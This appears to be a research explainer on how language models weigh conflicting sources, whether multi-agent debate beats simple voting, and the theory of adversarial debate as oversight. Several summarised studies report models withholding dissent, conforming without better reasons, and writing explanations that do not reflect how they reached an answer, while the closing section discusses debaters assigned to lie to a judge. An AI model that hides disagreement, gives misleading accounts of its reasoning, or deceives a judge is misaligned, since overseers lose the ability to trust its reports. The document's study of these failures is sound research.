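Citations work best when the disputed fact is about a document. They can settle whether a record exists, how it is worded and what date it bears. They can also show that someone had made a claim by a certain time, which often reveals who copied whom. In the LAWCHA exchange, Feurer called it startling that Messer-Kruse had written that he had "not endeavored to retry the Haymarket anarchists". Messer-Kruse complained that she had left out the rest of the sentence, in which he wrote that he wanted to understand them and their times. Anyone with the page can see that he is right about the wording. But that sentence can't settle whether his book retries the anarchists, because that depends on the whole book, and several readers in the exchange thought it did.

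A single citation can disprove a sweeping denial. For example, one page of relevant testimony disproves the claim that "the prosecution offered no evidence." Proving such a denial is much harder, because it would require searching every record that might contain a counterexample, and some of those records may be gone. A debater who argues that something never happened can therefore cite every source accurately and still be proved wrong by a record that neither side had thought to check.

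## How AI systems handle sources that contradict each other

A debater's search often turns up documents that disagree. In the harbour case, these might be the telegraph register and the harbour master's memoir. The debater can choose one document and ignore the other, report that they conflict, or merge them, for example by writing that the telegram reached the office but nobody showed it to the harbour master. That merged account takes the harbour master's word without testing it, even though merging can look like the safest choice.

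### Why documents disagree

The right response depends on why the sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four reasons and proposes a response to each. The examples in the table assume that the ship sank.

| Reason | Harbour example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary information | One document gives the time the telegram was sent, another the time it was delivered | Give both and explain what each refers to |
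| Conflicting opinions or findings | Historians disagree about whether the harbour master read the telegram | Describe each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | A newspaper reports 9 deaths the next day, and an inquiry later finds 14 | Use the newer figure |
| Misinformation | A website gives the wrong date for the sinking | Ignore the website |

Different answers to an ambiguous question are complementary if one person could accept them all at once. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car, so the results only appeared to contradict each other.

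Two of these categories are awkward for history. Preferring the newest source makes sense for a count that changes, such as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage. For a past event, the oldest document is often the best, and this rule would mean choosing the memoir over the register. Calling a source misinformation also takes a side in the dispute. A debater arguing that the warning arrived would call the memoir misinformation, while its opponent would say that the two documents merely conflict.

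Cattan and colleagues asked trained annotators to classify the search results for 458 questions. The annotators found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or findings in 115, outdated information in 62, and misinformation in 5. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each type is on the web.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the type of conflict correctly 65.3% of the time. A version of it with extended reasoning, asked only to answer the questions, handled conflicting opinions properly in 36.2% of cases. Models tended to present one view, or several views with a strong lean towards one. Having the model name the type of conflict before answering raised the figure to 73.3%, and giving it the correct type raised it to 87.9%. But naming the type first made the model slightly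 worse on questions with no conflict, where the usual mistake was to express doubt about a settled answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

Sometimes a model's instructions rule out an honest answer. A prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) asks a model to pay careful attention to contradictions between documents but allows only "(A)" or "(B)" as a reply. A debate judge who must name a winner faces a similar restriction.

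### Which sources models believe

A model that chooses between conflicting documents should base its choice on the quality of their evidence. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding an opening line that introduced the text as being about the question made the models agree with a passage considerably more often, while adding scientific references had little effect or made them agree less often. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, did not receive the web address or publication date, so the experiment tested their response to the text, not to its source.

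Later experiments tested whether the type of source affects which claim a model accepts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented people, buildings and events so that the answers could not be in the training data of the 13 open-weight models they tested. They attributed conflicting facts to invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Most models rarely replied that the question couldn't be answered, although they had that option and nothing in the documents settled it.

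A model with this preference would do badly on some historical questions, because governments promoted many of the false accounts in HistoricalMisinfo, the dataset of contested events.

Repetition could reverse the models' preference. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' answers |
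|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

The models preferred the government source when the social media claim appeared once, but every model preferred the social media claim when it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people behind it. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the government source.

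In the harbour debate, a model like these might favour the memoir because three newspapers repeat it, although copies add no independent evidence. The experiment also suggests that putting the denial in the prompt once, with a list of the four documents that contain it, could help.

Models also prefer some publications to others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models articles with the same content under different publication names. The models sensibly chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% when it was about computer vision. Other preferences were not sensible. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its social media handle. Telling the models to disregard the source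 was largely ineffective.

Models' preferences for certain websites can outweigh quality in real searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one of the two. When the worse result came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it avoided, the model selected the worse one 68% of the time. When the websites were swapped, it selected the worse one 2% of the time.

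Part of this preference comes from the source's name. Hiding the name weakened the preference, and models selected the same item more often when it carried a preferred source's name. Unlike the earlier study, Song and colleagues found that a prompt could help, in their case by countering preconceptions about a source. Supplying information missing from the search results also helped. They did not test historical documents, but a debater with similar habits might pass over a scan of the register on a little-known archive's website and cite a famous newspaper instead.

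### One agent for each document

When a model reads all its documents together, its answer can be swayed by how many of them agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents MADAM-RAG, a system designed to reduce this problem by giving each document to a separate agent. The agents' debate is cooperative because they have no side to defend.

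Suppose someone asks what year Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third wrongly gives 1998. Each agent, a copy of the same model, reads the question and a different document and writes an answer. Another component, the aggregator, reads all the answers and combines them into one, with an explanation. It should keep 1963 and 1956, because they refer to different people, and reject 1998.

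Each agent then receives the aggregator's answer and explanation, compares them with its own document, and either keeps or revises its answer. The aggregator combines the new answers. The process ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

To test the system, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. On average, each question has 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. They made the false documents by replacing the correct name or date in real ones. A response counts as correct only if it contains every correct answer and none of the false ones. The researchers also used two existing test sets, one with false information and one with ambiguous questions. The table compares a model that reads all the documents at once with the same model in MADAM-RAG.

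| Model | False information (FaithEval) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigDocs) | Both, with irrelevant documents (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The gains were large when the documents had one kind of problem and small when they had several. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% with no documents, which was better than when it read contradictory documents together. MADAM-RAG got worse as the researchers added more false documents, though it still outperformed the methods they compared it with. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

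Giving each document to a separate agent would make the harbour case harder. The register and the ship's log must be read together to show that the warning came in time, but no agent has both, so the aggregator would have to combine them. It would also receive four answers of "no warning", one from the memoir's agent and one from each newspaper's agent, and the design doesn't require it to check whether the newspapers copied the memoir.

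### Agents with different search tools

MADAM-RAG works with the documents the first search found. In *Tool-MAD*, the two debaters can write new queries in every round, and each has a different search tool. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and each search returns three documents. The agents label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

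After each round, the system gives both answers two scores. For faithfulness, a model splits the answer into separate statements and checks each one against the documents the agent retrieved:

*faithfulness = statements the documents support ÷ all statements in the answer*

To measure answer relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer might be responding to. The system converts these and the original question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averages how similar each generated question is to the original. An answer about telegraph equipment would score low if the question was whether the warning arrived in time.

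The debate ends early if the agents agree and both pass the thresholds of 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Otherwise it continues for up to three rounds. If that doesn't settle it, a judge model receives the claim, the full debate and each agent's average scores.

The researchers tested the system on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 47.0% for the model alone, 68.0% for an earlier debate system that searched only once, before the debate, and 71.0% for *Tool-MAD*. The three-point lead over the earlier system is uncertain because *Tool-MAD*'s accuracy on each dataset has a margin of error of about six points. With Llama 3.3 70B, the lead was much larger, with *Tool-MAD* at 74.0% and the earlier system at 56.5%.

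Giving the agents different tools raised accuracy more than letting them write new queries. When both agents used the Wikipedia collection or both used web search, average accuracy was about 63%, eight points lower than when one agent used each. Two agents with the same tool probably find many of the same documents and miss the same ones. Letting the agents write new queries added between 0 and 2.5 points, depending on the dataset.

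Correct answers scored higher on average than incorrect ones on both measures, so the scores carry some information about accuracy. But an answer can get a perfect score for faithfulness or citation precision even when the documents it relies on are wrong. The judge's instructions describe a higher score as a sign of "greater reliability", which could lead the judge to trust a debater that accurately reports a false source.

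### Showing debaters the conflict

Many systems store facts from earlier documents or conversations in a shared memory. When two stored facts conflict, the system usually gives the debaters only one, often the newer. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a system called DebateGraph to test this approach.

DebateGraph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "telegram – received by – night clerk". Two entries conflict when they have the same subject and relation but different objects. The system ranks conflicting entries, mainly by whether a later entry has replaced them and how recent they are. In the experiment, three agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, debated for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer. In one version, the debaters saw only the top entry. In the other, they saw the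 whole ranked list, with who wrote each entry, how much evidence supported it and whether another had replaced it. Everything else stayed the same.

The facts came from ten long conversations. For 122 questions, the researchers planted an entry that contradicted the correct answer. They attributed it to a writer outside the debate and dated it 30 days later, so a rule that favoured the newest entry would give the wrong answer.

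They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision (*P*) is the share of words in the answer that also appear in the correct answer, and recall (*R*) is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the answer given:

*F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)*

If the correct answer is "night telegraph clerk" and the system answers "telegraph clerk", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. F1 ranges from 0, when no words match, to 1, when all of them do.

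Showing the whole list raised average F1 from 0.116 to 0.456 and made the prompts only about 2% longer. The number of false entries accepted in the debate fell from 22 to 7 out of 122.

Rejecting more false entries explains only part of the improvement. Even if 15 answers had gone from a score of 0 to 1, average F1 would have risen by only 15/122, or 0.12, but it rose by 0.34. The rest must have come from questions where the debaters had given some other wrong or incomplete answer. The test also favoured the longer list, because the researchers chose questions whose correct answer was already among the stored facts. Debaters who saw both competing entries often had the right answer in front of them and had to recognise it, whereas in a historical dispute every account on the list could be wrong.

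The researchers almost missed this result because a debate can't resolve a contradiction unless the search returns both sides of it, and their first search rarely did. The system collected facts by following links outward from the people and things named in the question. It took the closest links first, whether or not they were relevant, and stopped after 40. Someone who spoke throughout a conversation could have hundreds of linked facts, so the relevant one was often left out. Only 12 of 51 planted contradictions reached the debaters, and showing the whole list raised F1 on those 51 questions by just 0.084. With a limit of 200, 40 of the 51 reached them. The larger effect comes from a new run at that limit with all 122 false entries.

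DebateGraph also had a trust filter meant to keep false entries out of its memory. It scored each new entry largely on how well it connected to people and things already in the memory. Originally, the filter rejected none of the 122 false entries, and after three repairs it rejected 3. The planted false entries always used names already in the memory, while only 53% of the correct answers did. In the harbour case, such a filter would give a higher score to a false entry that names the harbour master as the telegram's recipient than to a true one that names a night clerk whom no other document mentions.

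With the limit at 200, the filter lowered F1 by 0.075 and raised the number of false entries the debate accepted from 7 to 9. It rejected only 3 new entries but marked old ones as out of date 123 times, including some that were true.

Giving the agents the full text of the conversations worked better than any form of retrieval. On 100 questions that required combining facts or working out dates, the agents' F1 score was 0.503 with the full text, 0.304 with retrieved passages and 0.154 with stored facts. On a set where about half the questions had planted contradictions, they scored 0.609 with the full text and 0.384 with the best retrieval method. The full text used roughly 147,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, about 13 times as many as the stored facts.

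Stored facts did badly even when they contained the answer. Raising the limit to 200 increased the share of the relevant evidence that reached the agents from 30% to 76%, but F1 rose only from 0.154 to 0.155. The researchers conclude that a block of isolated facts is harder to use than the original dialogue. The loss could be worse for historical sources, because "telegram – delivered – 14:10" leaves out the clerk's handwriting, the neighbouring entries and any sign that he filled in the line later.

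The main result comes from one model and contradictions that a program wrote. On a second, Wikipedia-based dataset, showing the whole list raised F1 by 0.111 on the 33 questions where a conflict reached the debaters, but the gain across all 100 questions was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, when two documents conflict, passing both to the debaters takes little extra effort and leaves the decision to the part of the system designed to weigh arguments. In an adversarial debate, the judge should also receive both, because a debater with an assigned side has a reason to leave one out.

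### Curated evidence

Another approach is to improve the documents before giving them to the model. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating of each claim on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

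F1 has a different meaning here. It combines precision, the share of the model's uses of a rating that were correct, with recall, the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. The researchers calculated F1 for each of the six ratings and averaged the results, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

Without documents, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed for longer reasoning gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. But Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

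The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable database, and F1 rose by an average of 233% across the models. GPT-4o rose from 0.27 to 0.90, the best result among the standard models. That gain of 0.63 is somewhat larger than the one from web search. For GPT-4o mini the difference was bigger, at 0.66 against 0.35.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* quotes the researchers' conclusion that models are limited mainly by whether they "have access to the right information in the first place", rather than by how they reason. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because every summary in the database ended with PolitiFact's rating. The database returned the summary for the claim in question 96% to 98% of the time, so the models usually received the answer. GPT-4o's web search sometimes found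 it too, and 46% of its responses linked to the matching PolitiFact article.

The study shows that models can find and use a reliable verdict someone has already written, but not how well they would reach one from good documents that disagree. For the harbour case, an archivist could assemble a curated collection of the register, the log and the memoir, but it would contain no summary stating which to believe.

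## What further rounds of discussion add when agents share the same evidence

Suppose three agents have all read the telegraph register, the ship's log, the memoir and the newspaper articles. Two conclude that the warning reached the harbour master in time, and one disagrees. They could take a vote and stop, or read one another's reasoning and answer again. In a further round, an agent might notice a detail it had missed, or give up a correct answer because the other two disagree, but the discussion won't give them any new documents.

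### The early claim that discussion improves accuracy

Much of the case for further rounds comes from 2023 experiments by Du and colleagues on cooperative multi-agent debate, in which agents read one another's answers and update their own. The experiments usually used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. Prompts that made the agents slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

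Two of the tests measured factual knowledge. In one, the agents wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists, which the researchers compared with facts from Wikipedia. In the other, the agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam.

| Method | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent reviewing its own answer | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| Three agents in debate | 73.8% | 71.1% |

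Du and colleagues noticed that when the model was unsure of a fact, its copies tended to give different answers and then change them quickly. When all the copies gave the same answer, it was very hard to persuade one to change it. Discussion could therefore filter out some of the model's guesses, but the copies sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

Three agents also produce three answers, which could improve accuracy even if the discussion did nothing. Researchers therefore have to compare debate with a simple vote to find out what discussion adds. Du and colleagues did this for arithmetic, where debate scored 81.8% and voting 69.0%, and for school maths problems, where debate scored 85.0% and voting 81.0%. They left voting out of the factual tests on the grounds that the responses were not easy to compare. That is true of biographies, but MMLU answers are letters,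 which are easy to compare.

### Why shared errors weaken a vote

Voting works when agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%*

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and always err together, their majority is also right 70% of the time, so the second and third agents add nothing. If they give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three independent agents each get a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

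A standard formula converts correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*effective number of agents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Three agents whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent agents.

### Debate compared with voting

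Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much of the improvement from debate comes from voting. They gave five copies of a small model seven sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They compared three debate designs, each with two, three or five rounds, with a majority vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy.

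| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On these averages, voting alone helped more than debating first. Voting added 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama, and even the best debate before the final answer reduced those gains by 3.1 and 2.5 points, respectively.

Arithmetic strongly affects the Qwen result, because voting scored 99% on it and the best overall debate design scored 76%. Without arithmetic, that design averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%, so voting alone achieves about nine-tenths of that design's gain over a single agent. Llama's best debate still trails voting by 2.3 points. A historical question is more like the medical test than arithmetic, and on the medical test most of the Qwen debates beat voting by one or two points, but the Llama debates did not.

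Choi and colleagues also found that the early results in favour of debate may have come from the way answers were extracted. On school maths problems, the extraction method from the 2023 experiments failed to find some correct answers in the text and marked them wrong. With that method, debate between Qwen agents scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When every agent had to end with its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%.

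### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

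Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so each has a 70% chance of being right. On average, 2.1 of their three answers will be right. The expected share of weight on the right answer after one round is therefore:

*(7 + 2.1) ÷ (10 + 3) = 70%*

In any one debate, the share may rise to 77% if all three answer correctly or fall to 54% if all three are wrong. These changes cancel out on average, a property that makes the share what mathematicians call a martingale.

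The vote still gets worse, because all three agents now share the same lucky or unlucky change. In this example, the vote is right 78.4% of the time before the discussion and 78.0% after one round. If the agents started with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which would make them much easier to sway, the vote after one round would be right only 74.5% of the time.

The proof that discussion is neutral depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agents an agent listens to believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does. This holds for identical agents that all see one another's answers, but it can fail if each agent sees only some of the others. The second is that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. The model therefore doesn't cover an agent that changes its mind because another has pointed to a line in the telegraph register. Whether real agents do more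 than count answers has to be measured.

In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy mostly stayed about the same over five rounds. But on formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which suggests that wrong answers were persuading more agents than right ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises a competing theory of when debate can beat the first vote. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training can improve how models criticise what they read in a debate, so that their beliefs move towards the right answer.

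### Three roles reading the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a task close to checking a citation, in which agents decide whether a text supports a claim. The agents were three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat: a sceptic that looked for contradictions and gaps; an advocate that accepted paraphrases and direct inferences; and a domain expert that checked details such as names and quantities. Each gave a verdict, a confidence level and its reasons, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. If two agents agreed, their verdict usually stood. The sceptic's veto applied only when the vote was split.

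The table compares the panel with a single agent on six sets of claims.

| Test | What the agents checked | One agent | Panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | Claims about subtly edited Wikipedia text | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | Four claims joined together, all needing support | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | Answers written from retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
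| HaluEval | Answers that may contain invented facts | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims and their sources | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are too large to attribute to chance, while the other three differences could be zero. But the single agent was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so none of these figures isolates the effect of discussion. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single agent on VitaminC, RAGTruth and WiCE, the panel did slightly worse on all three, including a loss of 1.3 points on VitaminC, where it had previously gained 8.5.

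The discussion within the panel is more informative because all its members used the same model. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the agents had already written. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the median was 0.068, so a typical second-round argument added very little.

The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. In a random pair of second-round verdicts, one correct and one incorrect, the correct one had the higher confidence about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agents that were at least 90% confident were right about 58% of the time, less often than those 60% to 70% confident. An agent's confidence in the second round depended far more on its confidence in the first than on whether it was right.

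### New evidence and a shifted threshold

Ji distinguishes two ways a further round can change a verdict. The agents may gain new evidence or an independent inference, or they may apply a different threshold to the evidence they already had.

In the harbour case, suppose the register and the memoir together make it 80% likely that the warning arrived in time. An agent that requires 75% will answer "yes", and one that requires 90% will not. If the sceptic persuades the others to require 90%, the verdict changes even though the probability is still 80%. New evidence, such as a receipt signed by the harbour master at 14:20, would change the probability.

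Changing the threshold for judging a claim supported helps only if the old threshold was wrong. On VitaminC, the panel recognised 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for the single agent, and was about as good as the single agent at rejecting unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, the panel caught more unsupported claims but wrongly rejected more supported ones. The first speaker also tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% when only the order of speakers changed.

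Ji then tested whether better instructions would fix the panel's mistakes. On 120 new items, the panel scored 53.3% with the original prompts and 59.2% with the best of seven alternatives. The best version made the sceptic less likely to reject valid paraphrases and told it to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. It corrected seven items, all of which the panel had previously abstained on. That gain is uncertain, because repeated runs with the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points and this was the best of seven attempts. More tellingly, the panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong under every version.

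The three roles also made many of the same mistakes. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the six tests. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with theirs on some tests, but the other two could outvote it. By the formula above, the three agents were equivalent to only about 1.1 to 1.4 independent ones, depending on the test.

Some evidence favours discussion within the panel. On WiCE, agents that could read the full history of the previous round scored 83.6%, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't. Agents can notice different things in the same documents. If one agent points out that the log and the register use different clocks, the others can check this and correct their answers without any new document.

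### Conformity and lost answers

Agents that read one another's answers may come to agree without any of them finding a better reason. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated this effect from the effect of extra thinking time. They had three copies of a small open-weight model either debate one another or spend the same number of rounds reconsidering their own answers without seeing the others'.

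Debate raised accuracy by about one point over a vote on the first answers for two of the three models tested, and by a smaller, uncertain amount for the third. Agents that debated were also unanimously wrong more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. In longer debates, three agents' answers were worth roughly one independent opinion, so if all three finally agree about the harbour master, their agreement is little more evidence than a single agent's answer.

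Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, just after they had read the others' messages but before they had written any reasoning. When forced to answer at that point, Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer while working alone. The other two models showed a smaller or similar gap. In many cases, then, the explanation an agent writes when it changes its answer may not describe how it reached the new one.

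Agents' replies to one another can also give a misleading impression of whether they changed their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Under friendly instructions, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the message they were answering, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile instructions. Yet 92.2% to 96.6% of the models' final answers to the questions matched their first answers.

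When Qian secretly told one model to argue against the other's main point, the other changed its answer only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. A heated exchange between two personas may therefore be evidence only that someone told them to argue.

Batra and colleagues found that agents often gave way, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two experiments used different models and different kinds of question. Opinion questions have no correct answer that an argument could reveal, and models that start with the same opinion have no reason to switch. Neither experiment suggests that expressed agreement is good evidence that an answer is true.

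Discussion can also lose a correct answer that one agent had at the start. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 debates between open-weight models that ended in a wrong answer, and compared them with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups. What distinguished the failed debates was that the agents didn't recover:

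| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed too early | 20% | 71% |
| Agents kept a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Early agreement often began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Agents who started out right but in the minority failed to change the result in 13.5% of all debates and succeeded in 5.8%.

The initial majority went from wrong to right in 20.7% of debates and from right to wrong in 3.6%, a large net gain. Much of that gain came from medical questions, but on ethical questions discussion did more harm than good. Some teams could also search for documents or use other tools, and these totals don't separate the effect of those tools from the effect of discussion.

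### When another round is useful

In the study by Pitre and colleagues, the clearest benefit came from letting agents retrieve new documents, which cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining facts from several texts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but ignored correct minorities more often.

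Discussion helps most when agents start with different documents, as in *Tool-MAD*, where each agent had its own search tool. If one agent has only the register and another has only the log, they need to share what they know before voting, or most of the evidence will be wasted.

Sharing is not automatic, though. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models on tasks in which each agent held different clues and only the combined clues revealed the answer. They also derived a limit on how often agents can hide their disagreement before a group with a wrong majority loses its chance to recover:

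*c\* = γ ÷ (γ + a)*

An agent withholds dissent when it privately disagrees with the majority but states the majority's answer anyway. The highest rate of withholding at which the group can still recover is *c\**. It depends on *a*, which is how often an agent that withholds dissent then comes to believe the majority's answer, and on the net correction rate, *γ*, which is how much more often visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, *c\** is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

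As the model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of withholding rose above the limit. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain, and telling them to value cohesion reduced it. Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less often, yet turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. With reasoning on, they adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones.

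The evidence for mixing different models is weaker. When Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 maths problems, the two solved 17 together, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard 11. Pitre and colleagues found that teams of one model more often failed to correct their mistakes than mixed teams did, though they communicated better. In Qian's experiment, models from different companies disagreed more openly but were no more likely to change their answers. Adding a different model helps if it makes different mistakes and the others can recognise when it is right, but two models trained on much the same text may share a false belief about the past.

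Most of this evidence comes from debates in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and the agents then vote. Motger and colleagues found that researchers usually choose this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. Results may differ when a separate judge decides between opposing cases. In the usual design, it is sensible to record each agent's answer before the discussion starts. If the three harbour agents began two to one and ended unanimous, a reader could then ask whether the third changed its answer because of the documents or only because the other two disagreed.

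## The theory of adversarial debate before a judge

The case for adversarial debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to overlook the other's mistakes. If the claim holds, a debater that lies will usually lose. They hoped that training on many such debates would teach both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

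Their hope is about the end of that training, when the debaters reach a Nash equilibrium and neither could win more often by changing its strategy. A chatbot told to play a maritime historian may be far from that point. The debaters in the 2018 game also choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, whereas most experiments and public debates assign one side the false answer. Irving and colleagues do recommend assigning sides for testing. If the honest side can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play well should adopt it.

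### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support their hope with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the judge with a program, *H*, that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The table shows which problems the judge can then decide. In it, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

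| What the judge sees | Condition for "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One argument, x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An argument and a reply, y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In the third row, the answer is "yes" if one debater has an argument that convinces the judge whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than P. According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

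Counting shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose someone asks how many of the 40,000 entries in the telegraph register are storm warnings, and a debater answers 312. The debater then has to split that total between the two halves of the register, for example into 150 for the first 20,000 entries and 162 for the rest. If 312 is wrong, at least one of the smaller numbers must be wrong too, and the opponent identifies it. The debater splits that number in the same way, and after 16 splits a single entry is left. The judge only has to check that each pair of numbers adds up correctly and read the last entry to see whether it is a storm warning. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

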